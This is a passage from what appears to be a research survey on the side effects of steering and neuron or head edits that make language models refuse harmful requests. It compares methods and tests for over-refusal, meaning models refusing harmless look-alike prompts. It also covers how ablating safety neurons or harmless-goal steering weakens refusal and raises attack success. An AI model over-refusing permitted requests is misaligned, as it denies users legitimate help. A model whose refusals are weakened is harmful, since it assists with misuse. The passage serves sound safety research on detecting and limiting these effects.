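| None | 40.1 / 98.6 / 66.5 | 32.2 / 99.2 / 62.0 | 31.2 / 97.1 / 68.3 | 18.2 / 98.8 / 58.4 |
| AlphaSteer | 92.5 / 94.2 / −4.88 | 73.2 / 95.8 / −10.29 | 87.7 / 73.8 / −2.50 | 65.8 / 94.8 / −10.20 |
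| AdaSteer | 87.9 / 84.4 / −2.50 | 77.2 / 96.0 / −11.85 | 88.5 / 65.3 / −5.81 | 87.6 / 86.7 / −4.00 |
| AST | 95.6 / 66.8 / −20.81 | 89.9 / 63.2 / −21.62 | 88.4 / 47.8 / −6.20 | 87.1 / 28.4 / −17.20 |
| CAST | 82.5 / 82.4 / −3.44 | 67.5 / 91.4 / −1.16 | 81.5 / 70.8 / −0.07 | 58.5 / 76.8 / −0.52 |

On Llama-3.1-8B, CAST lowered MMLU by 0.07 points and preservation by 26.3 points. The model refused 29% of the harmless neighbours, up from 3%. On Gemma-3-4B, MMLU fell by 0.52 points and preservation by 22.0. CAST probably stays off for nearly all exam questions, in which case MMLU mostly tests the unmodified model. A steady MMLU score is therefore especially weak evidence that a conditional method leaves harmless outputs unchanged.

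MMLU also detects damage that the preservation score misses. Excluding AST, the three cases with the largest MMLU losses (10 to 12 points) had the smallest preservation losses (3 to 4 points). A developer who used one test in place of the other would have picked the wrong method.

The researchers tuned these methods on a separate validation set that included both kinds of harmless neighbour, an advantage many real interventions would lack. A developer who tuned only on ordinary instructions might see larger losses.

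The tradeoff also appeared in Llama-4-Scout (109 billion parameters), but the ranking of the methods changed. AlphaSteer had the highest correction score (79.7) and the lowest preservation score (74.8). AST, which did the most damage to the neighbours on the smaller models, scored 94.5 on preservation but only 62.5 on correction.

### How reliable are the two scores?

WildGuard's labels determine which responses count as refusals, so its errors affect both scores. Three people labelled 202 responses from different models, methods and kinds of prompt, and WildGuard's labels matched the majority on 92.6% of them. Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance, was 0.84, about the same as the agreement between the three people.

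WildGuard missed 11 of the 78 refusals that people identified and wrongly labeled four of the other 124 responses as refusals, so it probably understates over-refusal slightly. Canesse and colleagues say that this bias is uniform across methods, but 202 responses are too few to establish that for each combination of method and model.

The measured size of the damage depends on which model writes the related prompts. When GPT-4o wrote them instead of Mistral Large, CAST's preservation score fell from 70.8 to 60.6 on Llama-3.1-8B and from 76.8 to 66.4 on Gemma-3-4B. The methods still ranked in the same order on average, and MMLU missed substantial damage with either set of prompts.

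### Shared words and shared structure

An intervention can make a model refuse a harmless request because the request contains an alarming word or because it has the same structure as harmful requests. Canesse and colleagues measured these two kinds of over-refusal separately and found that they varied by method and model. On Llama-3.1-8B, AlphaSteer caused few refusals of harmless prompts that shared words with harmful ones, but many refusals of those that shared their structure. CAST caused more over-refusal from structure on Llama-3.1-8B and more from words on Gemma-3-4B. AST caused a lot of both kinds on several models.

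People who write tests for over-refusal tend to look for trigger words, so they can easily miss side effects that depend on how a request is structured. For example, if many of the harmful examples used to build an intervention ask for five methods with a list of household materials, while the harmless examples are plain questions, the intervention could respond partly to the request for a list. A test full of harmless uses of "kill" and "bomb" would not reveal this, but a request for five bird feeders made from household materials might.

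The remedy depends on the side effect. Adding harmless examples with alarming words may reduce the damage to harmless requests that contain such words, but it won't separate harmful content from the list format if every request for a list in the data is still harmful.

### Does this apply to single heads and neurons?

PatchBench needs only a model's responses, so a developer could use it unchanged to test an edited attention head. The published results may not apply to such edits, because all four methods steer the residual stream, usually across many layers at once.

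The arithmetic shows how the interventions are related. With the notation used earlier, adding a vector u to a head's output h changes the stream by uW. Scaling the head by α changes it by

(α − 1)hW

and scaling a neuron changes it by (α − 1)av. A fixed steering vector such as AST's has the same size on every prompt, whereas the change from scaling depends on how active the unit is. If a head writes nothing on the Python question, doubling it does nothing there. Scaling could therefore be more selective than AST, but only if the unit itself is selective. The refusal heads that Chu and colleagues strengthened also respond somewhat to borderline harmless prompts, so doubling them pushes those prompts towards refusal too.

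In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, Bosco and Srinivasan (2026) added the same refusal direction, at the same strength, either to the residual stream or to the output of an attention block. Attack success fell by similar amounts, which is unsurprising because an attention block's output goes straight into the stream. The drop depended instead on where they had estimated the direction. This comparison covers whole blocks and attack success, not single heads or side effects.

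Other comparisons did find differences between locations. In experiments on flattery, *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) reports that steering attention heads worked better than steering feed-forward outputs or the residual stream, and kept accuracy high. Each location's steering direction came from a separate probe, so the experiment changed both the location and the direction.

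Side effects can depend heavily on the choice of head. *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) describes a method for steering models towards truthful answers and ranks heads by how much damage steering them is likely to do. Leaving the riskiest 20% of heads unsteered raised the average score on a common-sense test and GSM8K from 29.3 to 56.6, but lowered the truthfulness score from 65.6 to 58.2. Much of the damage, and some of the benefit, came from a minority of heads. An edit to one head could therefore have almost no side effects or serious ones, and a developer could not predict which from an average over many heads.

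Common tests also miss side effects when interventions target smaller parts of the model. Eswar and colleagues' row edits passed an easy test on matched harmless prompts but caused many refusals on OR-Bench-Hard. ASGuard sharply increased over-refusal even though MMLU scores barely changed. It is still unknown how much editing a single attributed head or neuron would harm performance on closely related harmless prompts.

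### Forecasting side effects

Testing every possible behaviour takes a lot of work, so it would help to know in advance which ones to test. Ong and colleagues measured how steering one behaviour affects others in Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B. They used 67 behaviours, including conciseness, empathy, careful coding and strictness about refusing. Steering reliably changed the targeted behaviour for 47 to 52 of them, depending on the model.

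They applied each of these directions at five strengths to 96 prompts and sampled four answers each time. A judge model scored every answer for all 67 behaviours, mostly on a scale from 1 to 4. The side effect of behaviour A on behaviour B is

(slope of B's score as A's strength rises) × (width of the range of strengths)

Between 33% and 50% of the pairs showed a statistically significant effect, or about 22 to 33 side effects for each steered behaviour. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points. In a small control experiment, random directions moved scores by only about 0.007 points, so pushing the activations in an arbitrary direction doesn't explain the results.

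Some effects were much larger. In Gemma-3-4B, steering the model to explain policy more clearly when declining a request raised "initiative", the habit of offering unrequested suggestions, by 1.09 points. About 64% of the variation in each model followed one pattern, in which answers became more elaborate or more terse. The usual safety and capability tests aren't designed to detect this. For example, a one-line answer about Python processes and a full tutorial would score the same on a refusal test.

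### Why similar directions are a poor guide

A common shortcut is to compare steering directions by their cosine similarity, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. People who use it assume that if the directions for conciseness and refusal have low similarity, steering for conciseness won't affect refusal.

Similarity is the same in both directions, but side effects often depend on the direction. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs with significant effects both ways, 18% to 26% had effects with opposite signs, and no symmetric measure can predict both effects correctly for those pairs.

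An invented example with two dimensions shows how this can happen. Let the steering directions be v_A = (1, 0) and v_B = (0, 1), so their cosine similarity is 0. Suppose the model's later layers express behaviour A in proportion to r_A = (1, −0.5) and behaviour B in proportion to r_B = (0.5, 1). Then

effect of A on B = v_A · r_B = 0.5

effect of B on A = v_B · r_A = −0.5

Each direction still increases its own behaviour by 1. The direction that produces a behaviour can differ from the direction along which the model expresses it, so comparing only the steering directions ignores half the information.

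On behaviours left out of the fitting, the best similarity measure explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects. Asymmetry can't be the only reason it explained so little, because most mutual pairs had matching signs. Similarity to the refusal direction showed no positive relationship with the measured change in refusal in any of the three models.

### What predicts them better

The size of a side effect depends more on which behaviour is affected than on which is steered. Some behaviours, such as giving examples, change easily whatever a developer steers. The affected behaviour alone explained 34% to 49% of the variation in size, while the steered behaviour alone explained only 5% to 15%. The best simple predictor of size was therefore a behaviour's average change in earlier steering experiments, which a developer can calculate only after running such experiments.

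To predict the sign, Ong and colleagues used ordinary text from the unsteered model. They fitted a linear map T that predicts activations four or five layers after the point of intervention, and a probe r for each behaviour that predicts the judge's score from those later activations. The forecast is

effect of A on B ≈ (T v_A) · r_B

Here T propagates the steering vector through the model, and r_B gives the predicted effect on behaviour B. Among the tenth of effects that the method predicted to be largest, it got the sign right in 68% to 78% of cases, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common sign.

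The new method's advantage over cosine similarity is smaller than that comparison suggests. Cosine similarity got the sign right for 66% to 75% of its own top predictions, and the difference between the two methods was not statistically clear on any single model. The new method ranked side effects better overall, and it covers behaviours for which no working steering direction exists. But its top tenth of predictions included only about a fifth of the largest effects, so developers can use it to decide which tests to run first, but not as a reason to skip the rest.

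The judge model's scores may also be unreliable. A second judge model gave very similar scores, but when one of the researchers rated answers for 15 behaviours without seeing the judge's scores, the two sets of ratings met the researchers' standard for agreement on only four behaviours.

The same idea could in principle work for an edited head if a developer replaced v_A with the average change that the edit makes to the stream, (α − 1)hW, measured on the prompts of interest. Ong and colleagues did not test this. An average could also hide a change that is large on a few prompts and close to zero on the others, which is the kind of local damage that PatchBench tests for.

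### Harmless goals can weaken refusal

Developers also steer models for reasons other than refusing harmful requests, such as getting more helpful answers or output in a fixed format. Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) found in *Steering Externalities* that steering for goals like these, learned entirely from harmless examples, made three chat models more willing to answer harmful requests and made existing attacks more effective. The steering achieved its intended purpose, so a developer who tested only for that would have missed these side effects.

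Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, tested steering for personality traits and attitudes on six models. Some directions weakened refusal and others strengthened it, often in ways one wouldn't expect from the trait's name. One direction that strengthened refusal also made the models refuse many more harmless requests. When Siu and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B to make up fewer facts, the model became more biased and more willing to answer harmful requests, even when they steered it only on selected prompts.

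General capability tests missed the larger side effects. Siu and colleagues' measure of side effects stayed below 2% for reasoning, whichever behaviour they steered, but on Llama-3.1-8B it exceeded 10% for social behaviours, such as flattery, and for moral and political judgments.

In Li and colleagues' results, steering lowered Llama-2-7B's MMLU score by up to 8.5 points and changed Qwen2.5-7B's by up to 12.3, though they too describe MMLU and TriviaQA scores as virtually unchanged. Gemma-7B scored 22% on MMLU before steering, below the 25% expected from guessing, so its steady score can't show whether it lost knowledge. The TriviaQA scores of all four Qwen models were identical to one decimal place in every reported setting, which would be surprising if the steering was having any effect during the test.

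Li and colleagues' results also seem to contradict Ong and colleagues on similarity. In five of the six models, under one type of attack, a direction's similarity to the refusal direction explained at least 85% of the variation in its effect on attack success. But Li and colleagues studied nine traits and measured harmful answers, often under attack, while Ong and colleagues studied about 50 traits and had a judge rate strictness on borderline requests. Similarity may predict large effects on clearly harmful requests but not subtler changes.

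Even in Li and colleagues' experiments, overlap with the refusal direction explained only part of the steering vectors' effect on attack success. Removing the component along that direction from each vector reduced the average effect by just 11% to 25%. The vectors may affect refusal through other directions, or later layers may rebuild the removed component. Strong overlap is still a good reason to worry about a vector, but finding little overlap is poor evidence that the vector is safe.

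All of these studies steered activations more broadly than at a single head. They still matter for head edits, because someone who damps a head to reduce flattery or insults may not think to check whether the model still refuses harmful requests.

### A test set for one edited head

Suppose a developer doubles the output of one attention head so that a model refuses a disguised version of "How can I kill a person?" The developer could use the tests below to check for the side effects described so far. The last column gives a known case where a narrower test would have missed the problem.

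| Test | What it adds | A case that shows the need |
|---|---|---|
| The original request, reworded and translated, and attacks optimised against the edited model | Whether the repair works beyond the exact wording | Strengthened Mistral was safe on 87% of old attack strings and 62% of new ones |
| Unrelated harmful requests | Whether refusal became weaker elsewhere | Scaling heads in Gemma-2-9B stopped some past-tense attacks but reduced refusals of ordinary harmful requests |
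| Harmless neighbours with the same words | Over-refusal caused by alarming words | CAST on Gemma-3-4B |
| Harmless neighbours with the same structure | Over-refusal caused by the form of a request | AlphaSteer on Llama-3.1-8B |
| OR-Bench-Hard, with people checking new refusals | Over-refusal on other topics, and how much of it is justified | Row edits that passed on matched harmless prompts |
| Everyday instructions | Refusals or useless answers where nothing looks suspicious | OpenChat-3.5 stopped helping with 29% of them after ASGuard |
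| MMLU, GSM8K and IFEval | Lost knowledge, multi-step calculation and instruction following | An edit with a steady MMLU score that lowered IFEval by 8.5 points |
| Long answers, judged for accuracy, coherence and length | Wrong, rambling or unusually terse answers | The shift between elaborate and terse answers under steering |
| Flattery, made-up facts, bias and moral judgment | A new risk in place of the old one | Large shifts in social behaviour with steady reasoning scores |

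The capability tests are best run together because none of them is always the most sensitive. MMLU missed the damage that CAST did, but *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that one way of steering Llama-3.3-70B towards honesty lowered its MMLU score by 16 points, and that MMLU was more sensitive than two tests of open-ended answers. *ALTSTEER* (2026) compares several steering methods and reports that performance fell most in mathematics.

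For the harmless neighbours, the developer should also check that the answer is right, which PatchBench does not do.

The original and edited models should answer the same harmless prompts, so that the developer can count changes in both directions. If the edited model alone refuses b of n prompts and the original alone refuses c, the refusal rate changes by (b − c)/n. Chance alone typically produces a difference between b and c of about √(b + c). With 500 prompts, b = 30 and c = 10, the refusal rate rises by 4 percentage points, and the difference of 20 is about three times the typical chance variation of 6.3. If b and c were both 30, the refusal rate would stay the same even though the edit had changed the outcome for 60 prompts.

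The number of prompts limits how high a refusal rate a test can rule out. If the edited model refuses none of n harmless prompts, its true refusal rate could be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence, which is 8.6% for 35 prompts and 0.6% for 500. Ten variants of the same request tend to succeed or fail together, so 500 prompts built from 50 requests give less information than 500 unrelated ones.

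The developer should also run the whole set on a control model, in which a random head from the same layer is changed by the same average amount. If over-refusal rises equally in the control and the original intervention, the effect isn't specific to the chosen head. Xiong and colleagues advise repeating safety tests whenever the steering vector, layer or strength changes. Tests of a scaled head should likewise be repeated when the scaling factor changes, because a model that passes them all at a factor of 1.5 may still fail them at 2.

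## Why do harmless outputs change?

Tests can show that doubling a head makes a model refuse "How can I kill a Python process?", but not why. There are four main explanations, and several can apply to the same edit:

- The unit also takes part in other behaviours, which change along with refusal.
- The harmless request activates the same units as a harmful one.
- The edit is too strong or covers too many units.
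- The edit creates activations that the model never met in training, and later layers handle them badly.

If harmless outputs change because an edit is too strong, a weaker edit may restore them. But if a unit responds equally to a harmful and a harmless request, scaling that unit can't separate the two requests at any strength.

### Units that serve several behaviours

The idea that safety and helpfulness compete for the same neurons goes back to Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*. They took three base models, trained each to hold conversations, and then used DPO to make a second version that preferred harmless answers. To find the neurons behind the difference, they ran both versions on the same text and gave each neuron the score

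√(average of (a before DPO − a after DPO)²)

where the average covers all tokens of the models' responses. This selector finds neurons whose activations changed, whether or not the change affected the answer.

To test cause and effect at runtime, Chen and colleagues copied the activations of the 20,000 highest-scoring neurons from the safer version into the conversational one for every new token. These neurons make up 5.7% of the total in Llama-2-7B, 4.4% in Mistral-7B and 2.9% in Gemma-7B. They report that the patch restored over 90% of safety performance. On their main test, it recovered about 97% of the improvement from DPO in Mistral, 81% in Gemma and slightly over 100% in Llama-2. Patching the same number of random neurons in each layer had no effect.

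Chen and colleagues' training method could only rescale feed-forward activations, so copying all the neurons would necessarily have restored the safer behaviour. The informative result is that a small share of the neurons accounts for most of that behaviour. Ordinary fine-tuning also changes attention, and they say that its effect on safety neurons is unknown.

The researchers then trained other versions to be more helpful, to reason better or to extract information, and ranked the neurons the same way. The rankings for safety and helpfulness were similar, while those for the other goals differed much more. About 15,000 neurons were on both the safety and helpfulness lists. The researchers patched these between the safe and helpful versions of each model. In the table, a lower harm score means safer answers.

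| Model | Helpful activations put into the safe version: harm / helpfulness | Safe activations put into the helpful version: harm / helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | +9.7 / +9.3 | −12.9 / −3.5 |
| Mistral-7B | +7.4 / +7.3 | −11.9 / −1.1 |
| Gemma-7B | +2.8 / +2.1 | −8.3 / −2.9 |

Each patch improved either safety or helpfulness and worsened the other, so the two seem to need different activations from the same neurons. But both scores come from prompts designed to test safety. Refusing a harmful request can lower the helpfulness score, so the results don't show that answers to harmless requests got worse. Each patch also changes the activations of all 15,000 neurons together, and some of those neurons may matter only for safety or only for helpfulness.

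### What later work found

In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) found a similar conflict in reward models, which score possible answers while another model is being trained. They trained 54 small reward models, some to prefer helpful answers, some harmless answers and some both. For each goal, they selected the 10% of neurons with the highest average activation. About half of the neurons selected for at least one goal were selected for both, compared with 30% for random selections with the same number of neurons in each layer.

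In the models trained only for harmlessness, zeroing the selected neurons reduced correct preferences for refusal on XSTest's unsafe prompts from 99% to 71%, but raised correct preferences for an answer on the safe prompts from 6% to 33%. The same neurons therefore supported both justified refusals and over-refusal.

Tanwar and Atanasova also patched the shared neurons into the models trained for both goals, once from the helpful models and once from the harmless ones. They scored a task +1 if both patches moved accuracy in the same direction and −1 if they moved it in opposite directions. On safety tasks, the average score was −0.50, compared with +0.38 for random neurons. On helpfulness tasks, it was −0.04, compared with +0.09 for random neurons. The conflict is therefore clear only on safety tasks. These models also only rate answers and don't write them.

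Later studies disagree about how much safety and utility neurons overlap. *NeuronTune* (2025) reports only 64 to 104 neurons common to its safety and utility lists for Llama-3.1-8B, depending on the cutoff. Two random lists of 2,000 feed-forward neurons, the size used in its main analysis, would share about 9. The overlap is therefore probably greater than chance, but far smaller than Chen and colleagues' 15,000. Much of the difference may come from the selection methods and the length of the lists.

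Li, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, doubt that a stable set of safety neurons exists. They applied one selection method to ten different sets of harmful prompts, counting each row or column of a weight matrix as a neuron. Of the neurons on at least one of the ten resulting lists, 48% to 62% were on all ten, depending on the model. This share fell to 14–19% after they removed neurons that the method also selected for ordinary requests, so much of the overlap came from general-purpose neurons. A developer who avoids those neurons may be left with a list that depends heavily on the prompts used to make it. However, the test is strict, because a neuron missing from just one list counts as unstable. The study also didn't test the effects of editing the listed neurons.

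Even different kinds of refusal share only some of their neurons. *Perturbation Probing* (2026) lists the 20 neurons in Qwen3-4B that matter most for safety. Most of them also rank highly for prompts about suicide, but the most important one is not among the top 500 for those prompts. Ablating the top 50 safety neurons produced no harmful content and made a refusal about suicide slightly firmer, changing "am unable to" to "cannot". An edit based on a general list of safety neurons may therefore affect some topics differently from others.

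The evidence on reasoning also conflicts. Chen and colleagues found little similarity between the rankings for safety and reasoning. But in *When Thinking Backfires*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025) found that zeroing safety neurons at runtime lowered maths accuracy by 18%, compared with 7% for random neurons. Zeroing safety neurons also raised the rate of harmful answers by 13%, while zeroing random neurons lowered it by 2%.

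Both results can be right. Chen and colleagues looked for neurons that change when a model learns to reason better, but a model may need many other neurons to reason at all. The random neurons are also a weak control. Yan and colleagues reworded harmful requests to make a refusal more certain, and chose as safety neurons those whose activations rose strongly. These neurons may be more active than average, in which case zeroing them removes more from the residual stream than zeroing random ones.

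### Neurons that lower one risk and raise another

In *One Risk Down, Another Up* (2025), Meng, Cong and colleagues tested 32 models with defences against harmful content, social bias or leaks of private information. Of 166 comparisons of risks that a defence did not target, 77% showed a statistically significant change, with the risk increasing in 83 cases and decreasing in 45.

One of these risks was over-refusal on XSTest. When Meng and colleagues applied measures against bias and privacy leaks to models themselves, over-refusal rose in six cases and fell in six, by at most 14% of its original value. In nine models released by other researchers, it rose in eight and roughly doubled in one, although some of these changes were not statistically significant.

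The researchers then looked for neurons that could explain seven of the interactions. In one case, they had trained Llama-3.2-1B to forget private information, and its rate of compliance with requests for help with illegal acts rose from 37% to 50%. Their analysis had four steps:

1. They ranked neurons for each risk by integrated gradients. The target was the probability of a single token that signals the risk, such as "Sure" at the start of a harmful answer. The path raised one neuron at a time from zero to its normal activation, so this version can miss neurons that have backups.
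2. They kept the neurons that were on both lists. The privacy list had 787 neurons and the misuse list 2,884, with 281 in common. Chance would produce about 17.
3. They pushed each shared neuron's activation up and down by a fixed amount and measured both risks. For 83 neurons, the same push lowered one risk and raised the other. Another 133 moved both risks in the same direction, and the rest had no clear effect on at least one of them.
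4. In the defended model, they reset the 83 conflicting neurons to their activations in the original model, at the last token of the prompt.

They measured how much of the increase this reversed:

recovery = (P defended − P restored) / (P defended − P original)

where P is the probability of the risky token. In this case P rose from 0.238 to 0.309 under the defence and fell to 0.241 after restoration, a recovery of about 95%. Across the five cases in which the second risk had increased, recovery ranged from 21.5% to 94.8%. Restoring random neurons, matched by layer and typical activation, had less effect.

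Meng and colleagues also repeated the defence training in these five cases with the weights of the conflicting neurons frozen. Freezing them removed 35% to 196% of the increase in the second risk (above 100%, the risk fell below its original level), and the defences still met their targets. The changes to these neurons were therefore at least partly avoidable.

The defences are permanent changes made in training, often to many weights, so the 77% figure doesn't predict how often scaling a few neurons would cause a side effect. The pushes and the restoration are better evidence because they change activations while the model runs. They show that changing a single neuron's activation can reduce one risk and increase another. An operator who damped some of the 83 neurons to protect privacy might make the model more likely to help with crimes.

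That evidence concerns the probability of one token, however, not whole answers. The published restoration results also cover only the second risk, so they don't show whether the defence lost some of its intended benefit. None of the seven cases involves over-refusal. Some neurons plausibly link justified refusals to unjustified ones in a similar way, but this study did not test for them.

### Harmless requests that look harmful

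Strengthening a unit can cause over-refusal even if the unit does only one job, because harmless look-alikes may activate it too. Suppose, as an invented example, that a model refuses a request when

s·u + r > 1

where u is the contribution of the selected units to a refusal score, r is the contribution of everything else, and s is the factor by which a developer scales the selected units. A request is then refused once s exceeds (1 − r)/u.

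| Request | u | r | Score at s = 1 | Score at s = 1.7 | Score at s = 2 | Refused when s exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disguised harmful request | 0.50 | 0.2 | 0.70 | 1.05 | 1.20 | 1.6 |
| Harmless look-alike | 0.45 | 0.2 | 0.65 | 0.97 | 1.10 | about 1.78 |
| Ordinary request | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.20 | 18 |

Without the edit, the model answers all three requests. At s = 2, it refuses the disguised harmful request, as intended, but also refuses the harmless look-alike. It refuses the harmful request and still answers the look-alike only when s is above 1.6 and no more than about 1.78. The model answers the ordinary request at any realistic strength, so a test using only ordinary requests would show no side effect.

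A single factor also has to work for many requests. If another harmful request had u = 0.40 and r = 0.2, the model would refuse it only when s exceeded 2, and a factor that high would also make it refuse the look-alike. Choosing better units would help more than tuning the factor. If they lowered the look-alike's u to 0.20, any factor above 1.6 and up to 4 would make the model refuse the disguised request in the table and still answer the look-alike.

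Real models show signs of this problem. Strengthening refusal units increased over-refusal in most of the models that Chu and colleagues edited. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) traces over-refusal to the harmless parts of harmful training examples. For instance, "How can I kill someone without leaving traces?" contains the harmless phrase "without leaving traces", which a model might learn to associate with refusal. The study found that harmless requests the models refused were closer to such phrases, in their internal activations, than harmless requests they answered. This is a correlation, but it is consistent with the over-refusal based on shared structure that PatchBench detected.

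Resemblance to harmful requests only partly explains why harmless outputs change. Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, studied harmless tasks containing alarming text, such as asking Llama-3.1-8B to judge the sentiment of "How to kill a person?" They computed one direction from answered harmless requests to refused harmful ones, and another from answered harmless requests to refused harmless ones. The cosine similarity between the two directions was only 0.41 at layer 17, whereas they should be nearly the same if over-refusal were just a weaker form of ordinary refusal.

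Removing the direction for harmful requests cut refusals of those requests from 65% to 20% and refusals of harmless requests from 55% to 25%, so the two kinds of refusal share part of their mechanism. But the activations for refused harmless requests were closer to those for answered requests of the same task than to those for harmful requests. Refusal may therefore depend on the task as well as on the alarming words. The main analysis covers only 48 refusals of harmless requests, from two tasks, translation and sentiment analysis.

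Maskey and colleagues also patched the last-token output of single attention heads from answered prompts into refused ones. Even the three most effective heads each turned an over-refusal into an answer in only 3 of 49 cases. This could be because other parts of the model have the same effect. Even so, a head that contributes little to the unedited model's over-refusals could cause new ones if a developer makes its output much stronger.

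### Too strong, or too many units

In the invented example, raising s from 1.7 to 2 causes over-refusal even when the developer edits the same units. The right strength also differs between models. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* reports adding refusal directions to the residual stream on prompts that models otherwise answer. Refusals rose sharply in the Llama model, only a little in the Gemma model, and moderately in the Qwen model, where the increase was clearest at high strengths.

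The example also suggests why, in Sankaranarayanan and colleagues' experiments, steering a few heads strongly sometimes did more damage than steering all of them gently. Suppose that many units contribute equally to u and a developer scales only a fraction f of them. The refusal score becomes

u(1 + f(s − 1)) + r

When the developer scales all of the units (f = 1), the useful range for s is still 1.6 to 1.78. With only a tenth of them (f = 0.1), the range is 7 to about 8.8, so each edited unit must produce at least seven times its normal output to have the same effect on refusal. But a larger set of edited units is more likely to include some that the model needs for something else.

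An edit's effect on harmless outputs can depend more on which units it covers than on how many. Li and colleagues searched for safety neurons in models that accept images and found only 48 to 130 per model, about 0.01% of all neurons. Ablating them reduced refusals by 9% to 33% on prompts like those used in the search. Perplexity changed by at most 2% in seven of ten models and at most 7.4% in the others, and MMLU scores changed by at most 0.3 points in the seven models tested. By contrast, *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core* (2025) ranks neurons in such models by activation and gradient to find the essential ones, and reports that ablating a small number of them can destroy the models' language ability.

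Silencing safety neurons did little harm to other tasks in Li and colleagues' experiment, which is evidence against the view that these neurons are always vital for other tasks. But if silencing neurons that support refusal changes over-refusal at all, it should reduce it, so the result doesn't show that strengthening the same neurons would be equally harmless.

### Activations the model never met in training

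An edit can also push a unit's output outside the range that the rest of the model was trained on. Suppose a unit's output x never exceeds 1.2 in normal use, and a later neuron computes ReLU(x − 1.5). That neuron always outputs 0, so training never corrects what it would write to the residual stream if it became active. Multiplying x by 1.25 raises its maximum to 1.5, which still leaves the neuron at 0, but doubling x raises the maximum to 2.4, and the neuron can then output up to 0.9. This kind of damage would appear suddenly as the edit gets stronger. That could explain why Llama-3 suddenly lost resistance to one attack when Chu and colleagues strengthened its safety neurons, although they did not test this explanation.

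If unfamiliar activations are the problem, activations copied from a real run should do less damage than artificial ones. Chen and colleagues' results fit this prediction. When they replaced the activations of 20,000 neurons with copied ones at every token, perplexity on Wikipedia text rose by at most 0.1 in the conversational models and 0.5 in the base models. Eswar and colleagues saw larger increases even when they zeroed only 2% of weight rows.

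This comparison is confounded because the patches were also small. Chen and colleagues copied activations between closely related versions of the same model, and in Llama-2 only 876 of about 341,000 neurons had a change score above 0.1. The small effect on harmless outputs could therefore come from the size of the changes rather than their familiarity.

The average of a unit's outputs can also be a value the unit never normally produces. For example, if a neuron outputs 0 on half of all tokens and 2 on the rest, its average is 1. This may be one reason Tanwar and Atanasova found that the effects of average ablation varied much more between models than those of zero ablation. Even a value that the unit does normally produce can be unusual in combination with other units' outputs. If two units' outputs always rise and fall together, patching only one creates a combination that never occurred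 in training.

A researcher could separate the effect of unfamiliar activations from the effect of edit strength by comparing two edits to the same units. Both would change the residual stream by the same amount and raise refusals of harmful requests equally, but one would use activations recorded on real prompts and the other would use artificial values. If the artificial edit did more damage to harmless answers, unfamiliar activations would be a likely cause. If both did the same damage, the researcher would have more reason to suspect shared units or harmless look-alikes.

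## Can an intervention spare harmless requests?

In the invented example with three requests, one scaling factor had to suit them all. If the factor could change with the prompt, it could be 2 for the disguised harmful request and 1, which changes nothing, for the harmless look-alike. Several steering methods try to do this. Most act on the whole residual stream, and they share one basic form:

x′ = x + s(x)·v

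Here x is the stream at some layer, v is a fixed vector that usually pushes towards refusal, and s(x) is a strength computed from x. Ordinary steering uses the same strength for every prompt.

### CAST: an on/off switch

Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, introduced CAST, in which s(x) is either zero or a fixed value. They start with 4,050 machine-written harmful prompts, each paired with a random everyday instruction from a collection called Alpaca. They average the stream over each prompt's tokens and find the direction c along which these averages vary most. For a new prompt, they measure

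|x·c| / (‖x‖‖c‖)

which is the size of the cosine similarity between x and c (in practice they add a squashing function). The method steers if this number falls on the chosen side of a threshold. A search picks the layer, threshold and side that best separate the two kinds of training prompt. Once the switch is on, it stays on for the rest of the answer.

| Model | Harmful prompts refused, % | Harmless prompts refused, % |
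|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 Chat | 45.8 → 90.7 | 0.0 → 2.2 |
| OLMo SFT | 53.1 → 86.2 | 5.2 → 6.0 |
| Hermes 2 Pro | 19.3 → 83.3 | 1.0 → 2.4 |

A harmless prompt that triggers the switch by mistake gets the full dose of steering, and a harmful prompt that fails to trigger it gets none. If the switch comes on for a share p of harmless prompts, the refusal rate on harmless prompts is

(1 − p)r₀ + p·r₁

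where r₁ is the refusal rate on the prompts that trigger it and r₀ the rate on the others. Strong steering makes r₁ close to 1, so each extra percentage point of false alarms adds almost a point of over-refusal. Lee and colleagues also combine conditions, as in "refuse if the prompt is hate speech or asks for legal advice", and each added condition can bring its own false alarms.

Their harmless test prompts also come from Alpaca, so the table shows how the switch handles a familiar kind of prompt. CAST can do much worse on unfamiliar prompts such as maths problems. When Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025) ran it on three newer models in *AlphaSteer*, GSM8K accuracy fell to zero in all three, apparently because the switch treated maths problems as malicious. *ALTSTEER* reports nearly the same result for Llama-3.1-8B, a fall from 74.6% to 0.4%. In both papers, CAST was a rival to the method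 being proposed. The outcome may also depend on the setup, since Canesse and colleagues' version of CAST barely changed Llama-3.1-8B's MMLU score.

The switch can also fail to come on when it should. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) used CAST to reduce toxic text and found that this happened often, especially in Gemma-2-2B. CAST preserved capabilities but reduced toxicity only a little, and stronger steering couldn't help because CAST seldom applied any.

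More data of the same kind may not fix either problem. Lee and colleagues found that performance soon levelled off as they added examples, and they suspect that the number of examples matters less than how well they represent the concept. A few hundred maths problems might therefore improve the switch's handling of algebra more than a thousand extra everyday instructions would.

### AdaSteer: a sliding strength

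Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *AdaSteer*, replaced the switch with a strength that varies continuously. They take two directions from average activations. The rejection direction d_R runs from harmful prompts that the model answers to harmful prompts that it refuses. The harmfulness direction d_H runs from answered harmful prompts to answered harmless ones, which come from OR-Bench. They then measure how far a new prompt lies along each direction, and two straight lines convert these positions into strengths:

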